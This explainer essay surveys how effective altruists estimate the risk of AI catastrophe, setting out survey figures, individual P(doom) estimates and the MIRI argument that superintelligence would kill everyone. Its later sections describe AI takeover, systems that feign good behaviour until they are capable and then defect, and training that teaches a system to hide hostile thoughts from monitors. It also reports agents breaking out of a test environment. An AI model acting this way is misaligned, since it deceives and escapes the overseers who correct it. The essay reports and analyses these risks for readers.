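# Do effective altruists expect AGI to end in doom? How the movement describes the risk and promise of advanced AI

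## What are effective altruism, AGI and "doom"?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do the most good. It grew in the late 2000s out of efforts to find which charities did the most for the world's poorest people. Over the past decade or so, a growing part of it has worked on the dangers of advanced AI, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, at least as well. "Doom" is slang for the worst outcomes, in which AI kills everyone or humans permanently lose control of their future. Critics often say effective altruists expect doom. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials made the same claim in September 2026. Whether this is true depends a good deal on who counts as an effective altruist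 and what "doom" covers, and people use both terms loosely.

### From famine relief to AI

Accounts of effective altruism usually start with "Famine, Affluence and Morality", an article the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1972, partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. Most of us think we would have to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can relieve extreme suffering with little sacrifice have the same duty to help strangers abroad.

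Arguments like this led the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to calculate how many people a professor could cure of blindness by continuing to live like a student and donating the rest of their income. The answer was around 42,000 over a career, at about £24 per person through one eye-care charity, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In November 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year.

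GiveWell, two years older, supplied the data. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, worked in finance and had found that good evidence on what charities achieve often didn't exist, so they left their jobs to produce it. Comparisons of the kind this work produced are still the movement's best advertisement. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's official introduction, says that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. That December, seventeen people voted on a name for the organization that would house it and Giving What We Can, and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They didn't intend the organization to be very public, but the name caught on.

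Effective altruists now have three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and a supporter of the movement, listed them for an explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and called the last "the most controversial one". All three reflect impartiality, the refusal to give people extra weight because they are nearby or similar to oneself, and a preference for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Nearly 10 billion land animals a year live and die on American factory farms. *Effective altruism in depth* puts spending on advocacy to end the practice at $97 million, compared with about $5 billion for pet shelters. Someone persuaded by the bednet comparison has some reason to be persuaded by this one too.

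Effective altruists also extended their concern to people who do not exist yet, which led them to catastrophic risk. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If everyone counts equally, and vastly more people could live after us than are alive now, then an event that prevents those future lives is much worse than its death toll alone. Nick Beckstead, one of the seventeen voters, defended such a view in his 2013 doctoral thesis. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which turned many effective altruists towards AI in particular. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought existential risk and longtermism to a wider public.

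AI also entered effective altruism through the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The two movements share many members, and an Economist editorial, which the Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, describes them as having blended.

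Interest in AI risk and the far future goes back to the early years of effective altruism, alongside work on global poverty. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, respondents could back as many causes as they liked. According to the EA Forum history, 71% supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk). Funding shifted more slowly. Before 2014 GiveWell funded only global health and development. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped its founding donors give away over $4 billion.

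Longtermist causes and existential risk received 34.3% of EA funding in 2022, by the EA Forum's count. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit* puts global health and development at more than 60% of grant dollars from 2012 to 2023. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes the Centre's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, as acknowledging that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but saying that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so while the movement is under attack, but the spending figures support his claim, at least up to 2023.

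The turn to AI changed the kind of evidence effective altruists rely on. Researchers can test bednets in a randomised trial, but they can't use one to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next two centuries, an example MacAskill (2019) gives in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He answers that the scientific method, broadly understood, includes theoretical models and careful argument as well as data. That is reasonable enough, but the probabilities people in the movement attach to AI catastrophe are therefore judgements, and can't be read in the same way as GiveWell's cost per life saved.

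### Who counts as mainstream

Effective altruism has no leader, spokesperson or creed. The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps no register of affiliated organisations, and there is no official way for them to join. William MacAskill defines the movement as two projects: finding out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the findings. He deliberately leaves out any claim about what people are morally obliged to do. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 70% wanted the definition kept free of such claims. In a conversation with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he says that the basic idea is uncontroversial and that the real uncertainty is about which causes, charities and careers follow from it.

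Effective altruism doesn't require any particular belief about AI. A person can be an effective altruist and think the risk from AI is negligible, and the Centre says that many people involved also disagree with longtermism.

Any claim about what "effective altruists think" therefore needs to specify which people it covers. From here on, "mainstream" effective altruism means the founders Ord and MacAskill; the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill is a senior research fellow; and the surveys of the movement's members. I include the surveys because founders and funders may not think like everyone else. However, anyone who wants to answer the surveys can, and for that reason MacAskill calls the 2017 survey's results suggestive but not definitive.

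This definition excludes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI is the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Excluding it is a convention, and some of the history supports including it. MIRI staff attended the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, and Luke Muehlhauser's report on the event, *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, includes MIRI among the movement's "major strands". In the 2014 survey, MIRI ranked fourth among respondents' charities, behind three that GiveWell recommended. Nate Soares of MIRI later endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism, though not on MIRI's behalf.

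A critic who counts MIRI as part of effective altruism therefore has some basis for doing so. But this comes close to settling by definition whether the movement expects doom, since the movement would then include a prominent institution convinced of it. It is more informative to ask what the movement's founders, funders and members believe, and then to compare MIRI's view with theirs.

Rationalists are left out for a similar reason. They overlap heavily with effective altruists, but a rationalist may care little about charity, and an effective altruist who hands out bednets may never have read LessWrong. AI safety is also separating from effective altruism, according to Olvera (2026) in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. Olvera, who went to her first EA conference in 2017, writes that the field has built its own training programmes and that many newcomers join because they worry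 about AI, not because of EA. She also calls those who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity a loud minority. That is one insider's impression from her own circles, and it needs checking against survey data.

Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could both advance humanity and do great harm. But working at one of these companies doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, although AFP describes him as a key figure in its early days. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who also works there and remains a leading advocate of EA. With ties this close, any line between who is in the movement and who isn't will look a bit artificial. The least arbitrary rule is to go by what people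 say about themselves, which puts Dario Amodei outside the mainstream even if his views resemble those of people inside it.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

Definitions of AGI vary. Some surveys' definitions cover every task a human can do, while others leave out physical work. Leaving it out makes AGI easier to reach, so forecast dates tend to be earlier. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Many people expect AI to advance quickly from one to the other through an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that would follow once AI improves AI.

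An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems seize control from humans. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses perfectly obedient AI to seize lasting power. Solving misalignment would prevent an AI takeover but would not by itself prevent a human one. *Effective altruism in depth* mentions both dangers and compares humans who have lost control of AI with chimpanzees, who have very little say over their own future.

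Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, much as chimpanzees are still alive but largely under human control. Existential catastrophe, the broadest of these terms, covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The loss must be permanent, so a pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered within a century, even though it would be among the worst events in history. Because the definition refers to potential, how much humanity stands to lose depends on how good the future could otherwise have been.

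### The three choices behind a P(doom)

P(doom) is someone's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The expression began as shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers, and the press took it up in 2023. The number is a degree of belief rather than a measured failure rate. It depends on which outcomes the person counts as doom, what deadline they set, and whether they assume that AGI arrives, but people often leave these choices unstated.

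A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI takes over before the century ends, and if AI takes over, a 25% chance that the takeover causes human extinction in that time. For simplicity, suppose she also thinks AI cannot take over without AGI or cause extinction without taking over.

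| What someone asks her | Working | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives this century, will AI take over? | her direct estimate | 20% |
| Will AI take over this century? | 0.80 × 0.20 | 16% |
| Will AI drive humans extinct this century? | 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.25 | 4% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, but one headline could truthfully report that she sees a one-in-five chance of takeover and another that she sees a one-in-25 chance of extinction.

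The probability of an AI takeover also depends on the question's deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of leading to a takeover soon afterwards. Her probability of a takeover by 2050 is then 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%. If the deadline is late enough that AGI is almost certain to have arrived, and the risk after arrival is still 20%, her probability rises towards 20%, and it hardly matters whether the question assumes AGI.

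The choice of which outcomes to include probably causes the most confusion. In the example, the chance that AI takes over and humans survive is 12%, three times the chance of extinction, and a forecaster who says "doom" may or may not mean to include it. If she also counts an AI-enabled dictatorship, her total rises further. Olvera describes asking people in AI safety how likely doom is and getting answers about particular worries, such as power grids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and the health of democracy. Some of those could go terribly wrong without causing an existential catastrophe.

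Ranking people by their P(doom) is therefore risky. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century sounds calmer than the forecaster who gives a 20% chance of takeover given AGI, but their probability of extinction is two and a half times as high. Extinction by this route is almost inevitable only if every step is, and even a 95% chance at each of the three steps yields only about 86%.

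## What probabilities of catastrophe do effective altruists give?

Most leading effective altruists who have published a probability of catastrophe put it between a few percent and about 50%. The best recent evidence is a February 2026 survey of people who lead work on existential risk. Their median answer was 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the movement's best-known founders, put the risk from AI at 10% or less, while a minority of survey respondents gave 70% or more. These probabilities are very high for an outcome this bad, but someone who answers 25% still thinks humanity is three times as likely to avoid the catastrophe as to suffer it.

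### The February 2026 survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. Before the 2026 summit the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

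The mean is well above the median because some of the answers were very high. The most common range was 20–29%, but there was a smaller cluster at 50% and above, and nine people (15%) answered 70% or more. Since the upper quartile was 50%, at most about a quarter of the respondents thought catastrophe more likely than not. Olvera's impression that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity are a minority therefore fits this group. If anything, the survey overstates their share, because she was talking about extinction and these answers also include disempowerment. But nobody answered below 5%, so none of the respondents thought the risk negligible.

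The question doesn't mention AI, so the 25% covers all causes. The median for AI alone can't be higher and is probably somewhat lower. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Still, most of the comments the organisers published suggest respondents mainly had AI in mind.

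Respondents had more trouble with the term "disempowerment." One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. A third would exclude a future in which we deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of our values. A fourth asked how much control most of us have over our time even now.

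These different readings of the word must account for some of the spread between 5% and 95%. It's hard to say how much, because the organisers didn't ask for separate estimates of extinction and disempowerment.

The organisers also asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and 73% of respondents answered 2035 or earlier. Most of them expect AGI long before 2100, so it probably matters little that the question about risk didn't assume AGI would arrive. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

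### Who was in the room

Commenters on the published results mostly objected to the sample. One wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for people who hold views common at Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an Oxford building where several effective altruist organisations have worked. He guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them memos by the most central people in the group, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree.

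One of the organisers accepted that the guest list leaned this way, given that the event was about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had influenced people as much as the critic implied. Many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent. The memos the critic had in mind promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, so his complaint about them applies mainly to the respondents' priorities and less to the 25% figure.

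The complaint about selection is relevant to the 25% figure, though it's not obvious whether selection raised or lowered it. Another commenter listed groups that think about these risks but are outside the core cluster: MIRI, the campaigners who want to pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how multiple AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the average, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

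People's views on AGI also affect who enters the field, long before anyone is invited to a survey. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away, or that it will be easy to control, has little reason to spend a career on AI safety and so rarely becomes a leader in it. A commenter made this point about the survey, and the organisers make a similar one in their write-up. The 25% is therefore best read as the view of committed specialists in and around effective altruism.

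Self-selection can raise estimates a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard a similar question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, far above that of the summit's leaders. The question put to the audience added the word "unimpeded", which may have raised their answers. Even so, people who attend a public event on AI risk are evidently not a representative sample, and neither are people who attend a summit on existential security.

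### Earlier surveys of specialists

For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including MIRI's research team, people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and academics at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He also asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median for that question was 30% and the mean about 40%.

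The 2021 medians are similar to those of 2026, but they are for a different outcome. A future can be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been and still be wonderful. One respondent complained about this and said his answer was a compromise between a great future that falls short of its potential and one in which we destroy the world. Another answered 50% to the question about deployers' intentions but thought that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%. The 2021 medians therefore can't serve as a baseline for measuring whether concern has risen or fallen.

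Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation, so heavy over-representation of MIRI staff doesn't explain the high averages. Bensinger found less worry than he had expected. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% on a question closely related to his one about safety research, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did.

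A survey of risk scenarios published in 2021 is sometimes mentioned alongside Bensinger's. It went to 135 AI safety and governance specialists in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. Because it didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was, the answers don't give a P(doom), but they do help explain why people mean different things by the term.

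The specialists surveyed assumed that a catastrophe had happened and assigned probabilities to five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, several AI systems that seek influence and then take it from humans, AI that chases easily measured goals until humans lose some of their influence, war, and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The median respondent gave a total of only 50% to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

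None of these surveys covered ordinary members who don't work on AI. The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the movement's members, but mainly asks which causes they favour. Their answers can't be converted into probabilities, because they also depend on how large members think the stakes are and whether they see anything useful to do. Someone who thinks the risk is only 3% may still rank AI first. Members are probably less worried on average than the summit's leaders, since the people who took the risk most seriously were the most likely to end up leading work on it. But this is an inference from how people become leaders, and 25% is not a reliable estimate of the average effective altruist's P(doom).

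### What individuals say

The most widely circulated estimates come from individuals and usually appear in lists of names and percentages. These lists put very different claims side by side. The five people below are either central to effective altruism or AI safety specialists with long ties to it.

| Person | Where and when | Outcome | Time frame or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | *The Precipice*, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Next 100 years | About 10% |
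| William MacAskill | 80,000 Hours podcast, 2025 | "Doom" from AI, usually quoted without a definition | Usually quoted without one | 1–10% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Alignment Forum essay, August 2022 | AI takeover | If transformative AI comes very soon | No estimate; under 10% or over 90% is overconfident |
| Paul Christiano | "My views on 'doom'", April 2023 | AI takeover | As a result of building powerful AI | About 20% |
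| Paul Christiano | The same essay | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | About 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | EA Forum comment, 2026 | AI takeover | Next 10 years | About 35% |

Karnofsky's figure is the one people most often misread. Lists give his P(doom) as "10–90%", but he was writing about how confident other people should be. In his essay, he considered what would happen if someone developed transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) very soon, in a world much like that of 2022. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that situation under 10% or over 90%. His own estimate could be 15% or 80% and still fit that range.

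His view still rules out both near-certainty of doom and the confidence of people who regard takeover as science fiction. But it applies only to the scenario he described, so someone who expects powerful AI to arrive much later, after decades of safety research, can put the risk below 10% without contradicting him.

Christiano, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gives about a 20% chance of AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity will have somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. About 30 percentage points of the larger figure must therefore come from outcomes other than AI takeover, such as humans destroying their prospects with weapons that AI helped them invent, or a group of humans using AI to take over.

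According to a May 2023 newspaper headline, he gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". That is a fair report of his broader figure, but it is more than double the probability he gives to AI seizing power, which some readers may take "doom" to mean. Both of his estimates assume that someone builds powerful AI, so they are not forecasts for any particular year.

They are also more than three years old. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying in September 2026 that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no percentage, so the statement can't go in the table, but it suggests that his concern has become more urgent. The summit survey may also be out of date, because its respondents answered five months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test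 environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the discussion of the summit survey, a commenter asked him for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He replied with about 35% for AI takeover in that time, and for what would follow he said he mostly agreed with an analysis by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt guesses that if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance that literally every human dies as a result. Multiplying the two gives

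0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09,

or roughly a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in the next ten years.

The 9% is the chance that AI takes over in the next decade and that this causes human extinction within 300 years, which is Greenblatt's cutoff. The chance that everyone is dead within the decade must be lower. Shlegeris also said only that he "mostly" agreed. A takeover could also kill many people without causing extinction. Greenblatt guesses that, averaged over the possibilities, about half the people now alive would die if AI took over. Applied to Shlegeris's 35%, that gives an expected loss of around 17% of the world's population, or well over a billion people.

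Shlegeris gives takeover within ten years more than three times the probability that Ord gave to existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century. Takeover is a broader outcome if some takeovers leave humanity with a decent future, but the gap is so large that the two probably also disagree about the risk. The two founders in the table, both philosophers, give the lowest numbers, and the people who work on AI safety full time give higher ones. The specialists may know more, or people who were already alarmed may have become specialists, but five people are too few to tell which.

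Employees of AI companies have also given estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Because this estimate covers only extinction, and only within a decade, it is at least as alarming as the 9% above.

### How AI researchers compare

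Researchers who build AI, most of whom have no particular connection to effective altruism, give lower probabilities than the summit's leaders, though not especially reassuring ones. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was the same in 2016, though another team got 2% with a similar question.

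In the 2023 round of their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave different people different versions of the question. The general version asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A version with a 100-year deadline had the same median and a mean of 14.4%, and press accounts often quote this version's result as though it were the survey's only one.

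AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that the median was 10% for one of the four wordings in 2023, which asked about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the answer should be no higher than the answer to the general question. Respondents saw different versions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent. But if mentioning loss of control can double the median, a difference between 5% and 10% in surveys of this kind means little on its own.

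In the next round, which Grace's team fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. When the team pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. Although the median doubled, the mean rose by only about two points from 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

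Quartiles are better for comparing the researchers with the summit. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the researchers' quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1% | 10% | 25% | about 18% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 14% | 25% | 50% | 34.1% |

The median summit attendee is about as worried as an AI researcher at the upper quartile, and an attendee at the lower quartile is more worried than the median researcher. Leaders in and around effective altruism are therefore more pessimistic than AI researchers, but there is a lot of overlap, and Ord's 10% matches the researchers' median. Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The researchers' question counted disempowerment only if it was as severe as extinction and caused by AI, whereas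 the summit's counted disempowerment of any severity from any cause. However, the researchers' question had no deadline, which raises their estimates. The researchers also answered fourteen months earlier, and the field changes quickly.

Hanania interprets the quartiles more sceptically. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to. He seems right about the lack of consensus. A quarter of researchers say 1% or less and another quarter say 25% or more, so "AI researchers think the risk is 10%" is a poor summary. But disagreement this wide doesn't support confidence that the risk is tiny either.

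The surveys may also misrepresent the field's opinion. The team emailed 19,874 people for the 2024 round and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, or people who dismiss the subject may have been. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. It also connects this focus on extinction with effective altruism. Researchers could answer zero, so the wording can't have forced anyone to report a fear they don't have, but it may have led people who had never thought about the question to write down 5% because it felt like a modest number.

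The answers about timing also give reason for doubt. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the 50% date was 2098. If wording can shift a forecast of the technology by 56 years, it can presumably shift a forecast of extinction too.

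The surveys probably also miss many of the people closest to the most advanced systems, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Some of those people are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, covers video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews can't show how common such views are inside the companies.

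Most AI researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. Researchers also disagree about whether the risk calls for slowing down. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed, although 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

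## Why do some argue that catastrophe is nearly certain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, think that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They avoid giving a probability, but Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger who has also worked as an AI grantmaker, puts theirs at around 95–99% in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, while his own is below 25%.

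In 2022, Yudkowsky published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of several dozen reasons for pessimism. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Soares, makes much the same case to the general public. They mean the title literally, but with conditions that Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes about AI from a rationalist background, spells out in his *Book Review*. The claim applies to superintelligence built under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. Mowshowitz agrees, except that he would add "probably" before "dies".

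The claim is therefore conditional on someone building superintelligence. A person can accept it and still expect humanity to survive, because governments might prevent that, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Yudkowsky also thinks the problem can be solved in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work, he thinks they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

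In 2022 he seemed to have little hope that humanity would avoid the danger. On April Fool's Day he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. One reason for his pessimism, given in *AGI Ruin*, was that even if the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would catch up unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. The treaty that he and Soares now propose aims for roughly such a halt.

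The argument for the conditional claim goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so they can't directly choose or inspect a system's goals.
2. Training a system to behave well doesn't ensure that it will still pursue what its developers wanted once it is far more capable.
3. A superintelligence with almost any other goal would have reason to get rid of humans, and would be able to.
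4. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

Most effective altruists who work on AI accept some version of each premise. They mainly disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how strong a version the evidence supports, and the argument that catastrophe is nearly certain requires very strong versions.

### Growing a mind

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them. They set up a huge network of numbers, gather data and choose a way to score the system's outputs. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the score. The finished system works, but its makers can't tell from the numbers why it does what it does. Yudkowsky complains that researchers can draw interesting graphs of a network's attention and still not know whether it is planning to kill them.

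He doesn't think better tools for reading an AI's thoughts would be enough to prevent catastrophe. If developers caught a moderately capable system planning to kill them, they would know not to run it, but not how to build a more capable system without such plans. A less careful company might carry on anyway. If they trained the system until the tool stopped detecting hostile thoughts, they would be rewarding it partly for having fewer of them and partly for having ones the tool couldn't detect.

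This part of the argument is widely accepted. Alexander agrees that nobody really understands how to give an AI specific goals, and says developers have so far added superficial tendencies towards compliance. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI.

In a short review of the book on Twitter, William MacAskill replied that this ignorance isn't total. He said developers can watch a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape its behaviour in detail during training, look inside it to a limited extent, and train against any general desire for power. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI grants that engineers have these tools but thinks they are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to superintelligence. He gives the example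 of a model that researchers painstakingly train to stay within limits, only for the limits to fail as soon as users switch to Portuguese.

Collier makes a different objection in *More Was Possible*, a critical review for the magazine Asterisk. She argues that AI now works completely differently from the technology Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet his basic story is the same. She asks why the book spends so long on the fact that today's systems are grown if the story doesn't depend on how AI works. Her objection seems right about the basis for his view, because Yudkowsky was worried long before anyone grew a large language model. The way companies build these models therefore can't be the main source of his confidence. It could still make the situation worse, and Bensinger thinks it has. He says things look a lot more dire now than in 2010.

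### What training leaves behind

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet few people care much about doing that. They want food, sex and status, because those desires led to surviving children in the ancestral environment. Once people became clever enough to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners, they could satisfy these desires without helping to pass on their genes.

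The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unrealistic, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and forces them to chat with constant delight. If it prefers synthetic chat partners, it kills the humans and talks to those partners instead. Or it might find that certain strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, much as opioids affect people, and spend eternity receiving them. Or it might come to prefer angry partners, for reasons no one could have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such quirks. While still weak, Mink would tell its makers that it wanted good chats with humans, because that is what they like to hear.

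*AGI Ruin* adds a reason why a system's goals might go wrong while its abilities don't. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce bad predictions, but a system with the wrong goals can still get a perfect score if those goals lead to the right behaviour in every situation it meets during training. In new situations, it may then stay capable but stop behaving well. A system that understood this could also behave well on purpose until it no longer had to.

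MacAskill thinks the evolution analogy shows that you don't automatically get what you trained for, but is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. AI developers will be trying to produce systems that stay safe in strange new environments, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would go on maximising their offspring in them.

Defenders of the book reply that he has mistaken one part of the argument for the whole. They say the analogy shows only that the link between training and the resulting goals is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that developers will have trouble spotting and fixing some of the complications, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built a successor. Bensinger also makes the argument without mentioning evolution. He says that training tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect happens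 to score well, that today's systems show signs of such drives, and that companies' fixes seem to hide the symptoms without fixing the cause.

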